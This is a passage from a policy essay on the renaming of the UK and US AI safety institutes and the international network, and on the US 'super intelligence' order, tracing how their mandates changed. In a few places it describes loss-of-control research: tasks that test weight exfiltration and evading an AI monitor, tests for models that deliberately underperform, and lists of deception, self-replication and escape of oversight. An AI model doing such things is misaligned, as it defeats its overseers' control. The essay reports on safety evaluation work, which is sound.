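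The research plans that followed were broader still. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* set out six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. By May 6, techUK (2025) was describing work on human control, social disruption and the manipulation of opinion. For autonomous systems, the institute's staff had built 50 tasks that test the separate skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as smuggling out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job and evading an AI monitor. For human influence, they had designed a game in which a detective questions another player by text to work out that player's gender. The other player may be told to lie, and a chatbot can play either role.

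Societal resilience was "a new research activity for 2025". The institute planned to study overreliance on AI, changes in the labor market and the mass spread of AI-generated content. It was therefore starting a program on societal risks three months after the renaming, which Meyer took to mean the end of its interest in them, although bias was not among the examples it gave. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute was still publishing on human influence, with a paper on models that flatter their users, and had agreed to work with Microsoft on societal resilience.

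### Washington, March to July

In the United States, officials changed the wording first and the name later. In March 2025 NIST issued new instructions to the outside scientists who worked with the US institute through its research consortium. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a WIRED article reposted by EMEA Tribune, reports that the instructions dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and added a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also removed the task of developing tools to authenticate content, track its origin and label synthetic material. Authentication had been one of the few specific tasks in the institute's founding announcement. The National (2026) reported that the consortium kept "safety" in its name until 2026.

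Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the institute's new name on June 3. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are the first three risks on Biden's list, in the same order, without the fourth, system autonomy. Lutnick's staff may have left it out because they regarded autonomous AI as a speculative danger rather than a "demonstrable" one, but the statement doesn't define the word, and "such as" leaves room for other risks.

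Biden had told the institute to build a lasting capability for testing models before release. Lutnick kept voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations, but did not specify when the evaluations would happen. This second omission was potentially important because the joint work with Britain on unreleased models depended on access before release.

Some of the apparent changes were not new. Lutnick called the center industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and research, which is close to the role Biden had given it the previous October. The center also kept its place in the bureaucracy, as Burkhardt told an advisory committee the following week (*NIST Announcements*, 2025). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that guidance, testing and evaluation would continue.

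The main additions concerned other countries. The center was to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition, and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. The testing body would also take on trade policy, representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards. Lutnick did not mention the British institute, the Network or any allies.

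Lutnick also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards". This complaint is hard to connect with the institute, because Biden had made its testing voluntary and it had no power to stop a release. Lutnick gave no example of anything it had censored, and in the same statement he assigned it a good deal of national security work. Fortune (2025) reported that he had warmly praised NIST, and its AI work in particular, at his confirmation hearing.

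The White House released its action plan on July 23. It consists of recommended actions, so it is evidence of what the administration wanted rather than of what the center did. In the copy that appears as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the center's tasks include:

- leading evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers
- testing Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and publishing the results as appropriate
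- helping a Defense Department research agency develop ways to interpret AI models, control them and make them robust against attack
- publishing guidance for federal agencies that run their own evaluations, and hosting meetings on evaluation at least twice a year
- helping to write security standards for data centers and to protect AI companies from spies and insider threats

The third task restored part of the autonomy agenda that Lutnick had left out seven weeks earlier. The plan described the inner workings of frontier models as "poorly understood" and called for breakthroughs in control to support military and other high-stakes uses. But it did not explicitly request tests of whether a model can escape control, which are different from research on how to control one.

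### The lists compared

The table compares published mandates. The old British list comes from the 2023 founding paper, and the old American list comes from Biden's memorandum and the earlier work on AI-generated content. The new British list comes from the documents of February 2025 and the research agenda that followed, and the new American list comes from the documents of March to July 2025. "Dropped" means only that an item no longer appears.

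| Area | Kept | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: misuse | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, weak safeguards | None | Fraud, child sexual abuse images |
| UK: society | Manipulation and persuasion | Bias and discrimination, privacy | Overreliance on AI, economic disruption |
| UK: loss of control | Deception, self-replication, evasion of human oversight | None | Models that deliberately underperform in tests |
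| UK: foreign AI | None | None | Models from any country |
| US: misuse | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | None | None |
| US: society | None | Privacy, discrimination, freedom of expression, authentication of AI-generated content | "Ideological bias" (March), Chinese censorship and talking points (July) |
| US: loss of control | None | System autonomy (June) | Research on interpretability and control (July) |
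| US: foreign AI | None | None | Adversaries' abilities, backdoors, foreign influence, state of competition |

The two new mandates overlap most in the "misuse" rows. Both governments still wanted to test whether models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, relied on voluntary agreements with companies, and wanted closer ties with their own defense and intelligence agencies. Both had also become interested in foreign models. Kyle mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, near the start of the Munich speech, and said he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

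The British and American instructions differ even on security testing. Kyle said that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from", so in principle the British institute treats American and Chinese models the same. Lutnick's center was to evaluate American models too, but it would search only adversaries' models for backdoors and foreign influence, and its evaluations were partly meant to show which country was ahead. Kyle said that the British could not discuss their results publicly and would share them with allies, while the White House wanted some of the American results on Chinese models published.

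The two mandates differ more sharply on the politics of what models write. Britain told its institute to stay out of arguments about bias and speech. The Trump administration removed the older concern with discrimination from its center's mandate, then gave the center a different political subject, Chinese censorship. Testing a Chinese model for party propaganda may be perfectly sensible, but it requires somebody to decide what counts as bias, which Kyle said his scientists should not do.

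Only Britain added crime to its institute's mandate, while the US alone added opposition to foreign regulation. That opposition could put the partners at odds, because Britain is one of the foreign governments that might regulate American companies. Kyle had tried to preempt that concern in Munich by describing the British institute's tests as "not a barrier to market access".

Both governments kept biology and cyber, as the payoff model predicted, and both dropped bias and privacy without visible harm to the partnership. The result for AI development is less clear. The institutes had tested it together in 2024, and the payoff model predicted that both would keep it. It fits easily into the British work on autonomous systems, but Biden had asked for tests of whether AI models could automate the development of other dangerous models, and Lutnick's statement contains no such request. That counts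 modestly against the prediction, at least on paper. The survival of biology and cyber is also not strong evidence that matching mattered, because each government had its own reasons to worry about weapons and hackers and would probably have kept those tests even if the other had closed its institute.

### Did London follow Washington?

Meyer saw the renaming as part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Kyle presented it as overdue candor. Ministers may have followed the new administration by responding to what it had already said and done, or anticipated it by acting on what they expected it to do. They may also have acted independently, meaning they would have chosen the same name under a President Harris.

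Vance's speech probably did not cause the UK's renaming. Kyle announced the new name three days after the speech, along with a Home Office team, a role for the defense laboratory and a separate agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Governments do not usually arrange all that in three days, so the UK very likely made the decision before the speech, though the speech could have affected a few sentences of the announcement.

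British officials could plausibly have anticipated the American change. Trump had won the election more than three months before Munich, and news coverage had already shown that the US institute and "AI safety" in general were in trouble in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported before the inauguration that industry groups were lobbying Congress to make the institute permanent, and that people close to the incoming administration did not all support the idea. Ted Cruz, who was about to chair the Senate commerce committee, was a vocal critic of Biden's order. Then news came that none of the institute's staff would go to Paris with Vance, and its director announced she was leaving. NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* later treated both as signs that the American reform had been in preparation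 for a while.

Some of the wording suggests the same thing. The disclaimer about free speech addressed a complaint Vance was making in public that week, though it didn't correspond to any item in the institute's 2023 test plans. At a conference on Vance's itinerary, Kyle also praised American companies for taking the lead on security. None of this is proof, and ministers praise American companies in most years.

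Other evidence suggests that the two governments acted independently. Three days after Vance mocked hand-wringing about safety, Kyle warned of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI and cited the *International AI Safety Report* in support, which would have been odd if he was trying to please Vance. The British institute went on to hire and publish in areas that Lutnick's statement ignored. Both institutes had also been moving toward national security while Biden was still president. The US institute's taskforce of November 2024 covered nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Kyle said that he had been watching the British institute work on chemical, biological and radiological risks since taking the job in July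 2024. Two governments looking at the same models could have arrived at much the same priorities without either following the other.

We can learn less from the UK's refusal to sign the declaration in Paris than it seems. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. "This isn't about the US", a spokesperson told reporters, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* reports that the prime minister's spokesperson, asked whether Britain was following the American lead, claimed not to know the American position. Such denials are easy to make, and these concerned the declaration, not the institute. Outsiders interpreted the refusal in opposite ways. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed it, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with the United States. RUSI's *We Need to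 Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that it could show a willingness to defend the legacy of the Bletchley summit, which was about AI safety.

Britain did not copy an announced American name, because there was none when Kyle spoke in Munich. The Senate had not yet confirmed Lutnick. At most, Britain could follow Washington away from "safety" and guess where it would go next. The dates can't show whether Britain was guessing or following its own preferences, or that the United States followed Britain in June. American politics was enough to explain the March instructions and Vance's speech, and when the Commerce Department dropped "safety", it did not adopt the British replacement.

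Most likely, ministers chose the timing and some of the language with Washington in mind, but American politics had much less influence on the underlying work. Internal papers showing when officials first proposed "security" could change this assessment. The case that ministers were anticipating US policy is weak if the proposal came before the November 2024 election, and strong if it first appeared between the election and the Paris summit in February 2025. Even in the second case, they correctly anticipated the move away from "safety" but not the new US name, which used "standards and innovation" rather than "security".

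## Did a shared vocabulary survive?

British ministers could hardly have guessed the new American name in February 2025, because American officials don't seem to have chosen it until the last days of May. On May 29, five days before Lutnick's announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a plan that kept the word "safety". Axios may have been wrong, or the plan may have been one of several. If the report was accurate, officials would still accept "safety" in the final week, as long as it was paired with "leadership".

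Both governments dropped the shared word "safety", London for "security" and Washington for "standards and innovation". The payoff model predicts this outcome when each government's preferred word has little value in the other's politics. But "safety" could still be a convention among the Network's eight other members.

### Who kept "safety"

The British, American and Canadian names in this table were in use in the fall of 2026. The entries for the other seven members are current only to the end of 2025.

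| Member | Testing body in November 2024 | Latest name | The word "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Dropped in February 2025 for "security" |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Dropped in June 2025 for "standards and innovation" |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Same | Kept |
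| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Same | Kept |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, about to open | Same | Kept |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Same | Kept |
| Australia | None | AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025 | Adopted |
| France | None | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | Not used in English; the French *sécurité* covers both words |
| European Union | AI Office | Same | Never used |
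| Kenya | No dedicated institute | Same | Never used |

In November 2024, six of the ten members had institutes with "safety" in their names. Four kept the word, but the UK and the US, which had introduced it, dropped it.

Australia is the most informative case because it had no institute when the Network launched, and so no old name to keep out of habit. Its government chose "AI Safety Institute" nine months after the UK dropped the name and five months after the US did, so the name still appealed without the two countries that introduced it. The government may have wanted to match Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Or it may have seen "safety" as the plain English word for the job, in which case it would have chosen the word whatever other countries did.

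France did not have to choose between *safety* and *security* when it named its institute, which opened two weeks before Kyle spoke in Munich. French speakers routinely use *sécurité* for both, so the name would have been acceptable to the hosts at Bletchley in 2023 and at Munich in 2025.

The word "safety" stayed in use even in London and Washington. The British institute still goes by the initials AISI. The US center's web address still contained "aisi" in November 2026, after two changes of name. That month a wire story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), used "safety" in its headline seventeen months after Lutnick had removed the word from the center's name, presumably because readers would know what it meant. The *International AI Safety Report*, the review of evidence that Kyle had cited in Munich, also kept its title for a second edition in February 2026, although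 its secretariat's staff now work for a "security" institute.

### The Network finds a neutral name

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The trade press noticed that the new name dropped the word "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

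The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to the group's long-term priorities and to the pace of AI development, which the science of measurement has to match. These are good reasons to do more measurement, but they don't explain why a group that had been measuring models under the old name needed a new one.

The Network's 2024 mission statement used "AI safety" repeatedly. In the British press release of December 2025, "safety" appears only in the former name, and "trust" has replaced it. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, wanted to make trust "the foundation of progress", and officials linked it to AI adoption, new jobs and business opportunities. An American commerce official could have repeated all of that at home without political difficulty, unlike the mission statement.

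Britain also became Network Coordinator, a new role, at the same meeting that gave the Network a name containing neither the British nor the American institute's new term. The United States had been the first chair, but the UK government mentions only American membership in the renamed group, not an American office. Adam Beaumont, then the UK institute's interim director, described its focus as helping partners to develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI".

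The phrase "measurement, evaluation and science" may be a new focal point in the looser sense of Schelling's remark that negotiators need a recognizable place to stop. It described what the members already did together, so no minister would have to defend it. It isn't a focal point in his strict sense, because the members were in a room together and could talk.

The Americans probably found "measurement" the easiest word to accept. NIST is a measurement agency, and its list of the center's publications includes a piece from about that time on "gold-standard AI measurement science". NIST later posted a set of the Network's recommended practices under the new name, which shows that the US center was willing to use the name, though not that it had proposed it.

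A focal point should also attract newcomers, and there is little sign of that. Among the three members whose office names are certain for the fall of 2026, Canada kept "safety" and Britain kept "security". The United States chose a new name within a year of the San Diego meeting and used none of the Network's words. The neutral title seems to work well for a shared meeting, while each government still calls its own office whatever suits it at home. This arrangement resolves the naming dispute fairly easily, which suggests that the dispute never caused much trouble.

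### An order to say "super intelligence"

The ten governments still agreed to call the technology AI until September 2026, when President Trump abandoned that term too. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, Trump proposed the new term in a speech to the UN General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, and Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in the order that followed.

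Trump signed that order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29, about a week after the speech. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), executive departments and agencies must replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory material. The requirement applies only to the "maximum extent permitted by law", and the exceptions are wide. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and documents keep their old wording until someone with the authority to do so amends them.

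The order defines super intelligence the way federal law already defines artificial intelligence, as any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition is oddly broad and would include a program that recommends films.

The official term also covers film recommendations, but researchers and companies have long used "superintelligence", usually as one word, for something far rarer. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes it as a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some experts consider the official term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

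Trump also gave Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, 60 days to propose a proper legal definition of super intelligence for Congress. The proposal was to consider changing the existing definition of AI and include advice on applying the new one across the executive branch. Counting 60 days puts the deadline at November 28. On December 6, Giella still defined the new term with the old statutory wording.

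This definition matters much more to the partnership with Britain than the word does. If "SI" means exactly what "AI" meant, a British tester can read an American document by replacing one abbreviation with the other, and the two governments are still discussing the same systems. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, perhaps limited to the most capable models, the terms would no longer be interchangeable. An American standard for SI systems might then leave out models that British testers cover under AI, and a reader could not tell which ones from the names.

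Kyle's speech in Munich had created the reverse problem by giving "security" a broader meaning than the one both governments had used. Whether two governments use the same word therefore doesn't show whether they mean the same thing. The British change in 2025 carried some risk of misunderstanding, but the American change in 2026 has not so far.

Wiley Rein warned that federal language could begin to diverge from the references to AI in international industry standards, state laws, and companies' governance rules and compliance programs. Shared terms are useful in all of these. A standards committee needs a term to refer to the same systems in every country, and a company that sells in twenty countries doesn't want to maintain two sets of terms. But Trump's order drops the shared term mainly where a mismatch would do little harm, because its exceptions let contracts, grants and regulations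 already in force keep the old term, and these make up most of the American documents where a mismatch would cause problems.

### The center's second new name

The order reached the US center quickly. NIST retitled its main web page on the subject, which dates from 2017, as *Super intelligence*, and last edited it on September 30, the day after Trump signed. (The first items listed on the page still include NIST's "AI Risk Management Framework", a published document and so exempt.)

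By October 12 the center itself had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the name that day in reporting plans to move three of the center's senior officials. This is the earliest known dated use. The center's NIST page gives no date for the change, and no separate order or announcement of it has surfaced. Judging from the dates, the Commerce Department most likely made the change between September 29 and October 12, as part of carrying out the order. Lutnick's renaming in June 2025, by contrast, came with a signed statement and a list of new tasks.

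Simple substitution would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The new name instead adds "Advancing" and puts "innovation" before "standards", which makes the acronym one letter longer than the old one. The most likely reason is that officials wanted people to keep recognizing the center, and perhaps to keep pronouncing its name the same way.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same tasks that Lutnick set in 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI". The center still concentrates on "demonstrable risks", with the same three examples, and still opposes burdensome foreign regulation. Its task is now to secure American dominance of international "SI standards", although no other country is known to be writing standards under that name. The page also lists the Department of Defense as a partner and doesn't use the title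 "Department of War", which Trump had given it in an earlier order.

The new vocabulary has also reached the technical work. Among the center's latest publications, NIST lists a draft on "Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift", open for public comment until February 22, 2027, and a set of practices for handling incidents in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". Uplift means what it did in the UK institute's early tests, which is how much a system helps somebody do real harm. Earlier guidance was numbered NIST AI 800-3 and NIST AI 800-4, but the uplift draft is NIST SP 2400-801, perhaps because the old series had "AI" in its name.

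A British specialist would need about a minute to work out what "SI-driven uplift" means. It is harder to establish whether the practices in the draft match British ones and whether the two institutes' testers could compare results. The title doesn't help answer either question.

This second renaming is a cleaner test than the first because the same administration had chosen the name it was now discarding. The name that Lutnick had presented as a fresh start lasted sixteen months, until Trump preferred another word to "AI". In the payoff model, the domestic payoff of keeping a name can therefore collapse without an election, and for reasons that no partner could have foreseen. A foreign government would be unwise to rename its institute every time to keep up.

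### Uneven use at home

American officials have strong reasons to comply. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", according to Giella. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes internal NASA documents and meeting recordings that showed senior officials pressing to speed up the switch while employees raised concerns. In October, the State Department sent its staff a cable that extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

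The cable matters most for relations between governments because it applies to the people whose job is to talk to foreign partners. An American diplomat now has to say "super intelligence" in speeches to counterparts who say "AI". The exception for legal language should limit the damage if it covers the wording of agreements.

Giella found that most agencies were complying by early December, but not consistently. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its program to secure the AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the same web page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, but six of the twelve projects listed have "AI" in their names, including the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization (MAESTRO).

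These lapses could be simple slowness, since the order was less than ten weeks old. But some of them show why a word can persist even when a president wants it gone. Scientists have built names around "AI", the statutes that fund the work use it, and people outside the government search for it. An agency that wrote only "SI" would immediately lose something, whatever the White House thought, which makes the use of "AI" self-enforcing in Stein's sense. "Safety" had far less of this support. Officials could remove it from an institute's name without rewriting a statute or confusing anyone who searched for AI. That may be why it disappeared from the center's title in a week, while "AI" still appears throughout the Energy Department's website.

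Some American politicians have refused to adopt the new term. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near real superintelligence. If Lieu is right, Kratsios's definition will not become law soon, and the new term will depend on an executive order that a later president can revoke.

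### Did anyone abroad follow?

A foreign government deciding whether to say "super intelligence" would have to consider how long Washington will keep using the term. The benefit of matching Washington looks small, because the definition hasn't changed and everybody can translate between the terms. It is uncertain whether Washington will keep the term, because its use rests on an executive order and California has already rejected it.

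No other government is known to have adopted "super intelligence", and the best evidence comes from two of Washington's closest partners. Britain and Canada announced a renewed agreement on October 13, two weeks after the order. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) uses "AI" throughout and never uses "super intelligence". Two weeks is a short time, and two countries can't stand for the rest of the Network. Still, if American leverage determined British vocabulary, the new term could easily have appeared in this agreement. Britain had moved away from "safety" soon after Washington cooled toward it, but it kept "AI" when Washington changed terms, even though its new prime minister, Burnham, could have presented a change as a fresh start.

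The agreement is also a direct test of whether joint work needs matching names, because it commits the "Canadian AI Safety Institute" and the "UK AI Security Institute" to cooperate. The two governments gave three priorities:

- interoperable standards for AI security, and a search for areas where common international standards would help
- more exchange of information, with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States, as the channel for sensitive reports
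- regular technical exchanges on what frontier models can do, on new risks and on methods of evaluation

British and Canadian officials gave no sign that the names were a difficulty, and apparently treat "AI safety" and "AI security" as local terms for the same thing. The first version of their partnership, in May 2024, was about the "Science of AI Safety". The British headline in 2026 used the British term, "AI security", while the Canadian institute kept its name. The Cabinet Office used "AI security" for the joint work but "AI safety" for a meeting that the Canadian minister Evan Solomon had convened in September.

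The agreement is weaker evidence that joint testing can go ahead under different names. Britain and Canada undertook only to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, and no test by the two institutes is known to have resulted from the agreement. There is only thin evidence that the mismatch in names made them cautious. The British and American institutes, which had identical names in April 2024, went a little further by stating an intention to run at least one joint test, but that is one clause in one memorandum, and they too undertook only to explore staff exchanges.

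A difference in words could eventually cause trouble in the standards. Unlike a press release, a technical standard has to specify whether "AI security" has its older, narrow meaning or Kyle's broader one, because an engineer has to know whether to test a model's defenses against theft or its tendency to help with cyberattacks. So the two governments will have to agree on definitions for the standards, and they could do so without either institute changing its name.

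The British and American institutes had already gone further than this, completing a joint exercise as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST listed the exercise in the summer of 2026. The two names have only the word "AI" in common, so the institutes did not need a shared name to work together.

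## Why did the word "safety" become politically contested?

Testers could do their work without the word "safety", but politicians in both countries went to some trouble to remove it. By 2025, "AI safety" covered at least four different jobs. One was protecting the public from biased or harmful content, which in Washington was part of an older dispute over who polices speech. Politicians who objected to that job attacked the whole term, and officials who wanted the other three done had little reason to defend the term when they could use another.

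### Four jobs for one word

The jobs overlap, but a tester would go about each one differently:

- preventing catastrophe, by finding out whether a model deceives its operators, copies itself or could otherwise escape control
- protecting people from bias and harmful content, by looking for discrimination, hateful text or misinformation in what a model writes
- making a reliable product, by checking how often a model gives wrong answers or fails on unfamiliar inputs
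- defending against misuse, by measuring how much a model helps somebody who wants to build a weapon or break into a network

At first, politicians encouraged the broadest reading of "safety". Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the UK institute, said in 2023 that it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

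In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a similarly broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that in practice researchers often treat the field as being about catastrophes from future systems, with bias and privacy at the margins. They describe a gap between the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and the operative concept, which determines what they include. The UK institute had the same gap, since its founding definition of safety was far broader than its joint tests. When Kyle said he was being honest about the work, he was in effect replacing the manifest concept with the operative one.

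Other researchers defined safety differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines it as the avoidance of unintended harm, which would leave deliberate misuse to security. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects to equating safety with product reliability. Its argument comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that reliability is a property of a component, while safety is a property of the whole system. For example, an AI model that forecasts the weather for aviation may be unreliable without endangering anyone if the rest of the system keeps its bad forecasts from causing harm. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, found a much wider range of concerns than the recent public focus on existential risk would suggest.

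### How "safety" came to mean censorship

The American attack on the word began before Trump returned to office, and it concerned regulation as much as speech. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) sets out Senator Ted Cruz's objections to NIST's guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. Cruz expected that companies would have to treat the guidance as a regulatory framework, and complained that a foreign research center had helped to shape it. He also warned against letting foreign nations dictate American AI policy. This charge was awkward for a partnership with Britain, because a senator who reasons this way would see matching a partner as a drawback, while the payoff model treats it as a benefit.

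In December 2024 a House subcommittee published a report called "Censorship's Next Frontier". *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (Hageman, 2026) quotes the subcommittee's accusation that the Biden administration pressed companies to "advance equity" and reduce biased outputs. The subcommittee saw pre-deployment testing as part of the problem, adding that companies had even let the government inspect new models before release. The UK institute and the US center published their joint report on o1 that same month.

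In Paris on February 11, 2025, Vice President Vance accepted one meaning of "safe" and rejected another, a distinction few of the word's critics made. "Of course, we want to ensure the internet is a safe place", Vance (2025) said in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, but he argued that keeping a predator away from a child online is different from keeping adults away from an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He was talking about European internet law, not about testing institutes.

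Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, grouped the meanings of "safety" together. In the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he put the word in quotation marks. By asking members of the US institute's research consortium to promote fairness and "trustworthy and responsible AI", he argued, the Biden administration was building a framework that "could be used for policing speech". NIST also grouped the terms, dropping both safety and fairness from the consortium's expected skills, as Smith recounts in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (2025).

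There is a reasonable case for the administration's view. Biden officials had put fairness, privacy and weapons under one heading. MeriTalk reports that Cruz complained about another NIST program, which tested AI products for risks that included offensive and hateful speech. Such a test requires someone to decide what counts as hateful, and a company can still feel pressured by a voluntary test when the government running it can also regulate the company. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting regulation that was both "risk-averse" and "speech-limiting", and on that view overregulation and censorship are parts of the same tendency.

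The case against the institute itself is much weaker. Neither of its joint tests with Britain examined a model's opinions. The safeguard tests came closest, since they assume that somebody has decided which requests a model should refuse. Cruz's phrase "could be used" concerns what a framework might allow, not anything the institute had done. Lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, looked for evidence by requesting institute records containing words such as "misinformation" and "bias", according to the group's *ADF asks Commerce Dept if Biden admin pressured AI developers*, but a records request is evidence only of suspicion.

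"Security" was also contested in Washington. In June 2025 Lutnick complained of censorship under the guise of "national security", and didn't mention safety as a guise. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, Cruz accused a different agency, which had dealt with social media companies, of policing speech under the guise of both safety and security. This may help explain why the Commerce Department didn't adopt "security", the word the British chose. The accusation continued after the name changed. Hageman, a Republican congresswoman from Wyoming, made it in July 2026 in support of a bill that would let citizens sue officials who use AI to violate their right to free speech.

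### What people expected of the new names

British ministers argued that "security" described the serious risks more precisely. Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that the new name matched what the public expected of the institute, and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. This is a good argument for focusing a small staff on the worst dangers. A government spokesperson quoted in SC UK's *More Than a Name* called the resulting mandate "crystal clear".

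The meaning of the new name wasn't clear to everyone. An executive at the software company Elastic welcomed it, noting that people already used AI to spread misinformation and manipulate public discourse. Fortune reported that the institute would no longer work on AI-fueled disinformation. The British press release mentioned neither misinformation nor disinformation, only "bias or freedom of speech", so the executive and the magazine drew opposite conclusions from the same announcement. Specialists don't agree on what "security" means either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) uses "AI security" for the area where AI meets cybersecurity, and notes that others extend the term to national security strategy.

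Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Independent that the narrower focus might leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. He said scandals over biased systems in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands showed how neglect could turn the public against AI. Kyle said other programs in his department handled bias. That only partly answers the concern, because the main program he named funds solutions to bias, which is useful but doesn't replace a government team that examines the most advanced models for it.

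AI Now, an American research institute, was worried about military AI, and its statement on the renaming doesn't mention bias. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, saw the partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward military uses of AI. Models used for these purposes can have security holes of their own, and attackers may be able to extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the renamed institute might investigate this but feared superficial checks that gave the systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The British government had announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day, which strengthened the last point somewhat. But going back to "safety" would not have resolved the concern about military AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025)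 argues that AI developers had already used a loose meaning of "safety" to promote frameworks that fall short of military standards.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, took the most reassuring view of the American renaming. In a statement published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Carson said that the institute's "core mission" would continue under a new name and that this reflected support from both parties, industry and the public. The group pointed out that NIST's AI evaluation work had begun in Trump's first term. If so, the new name gave Republicans a way to keep a body they might otherwise have closed.

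An advocacy group that wants lawmakers to fund something has reasons to sound cheerful, so it helps that an opponent reached the same conclusion. MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #7* (2025), part of a list of 57 alleged censorship initiatives under Biden, complains that the Trump administration "simply rebranded" the institute instead of dismantling it. Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, disagreed with both and argued that the renaming marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness. The lists of tasks support Carson's view on weapons and cyberattacks, and Carvao's on most other tasks.

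### A contested concept, or a confused one?

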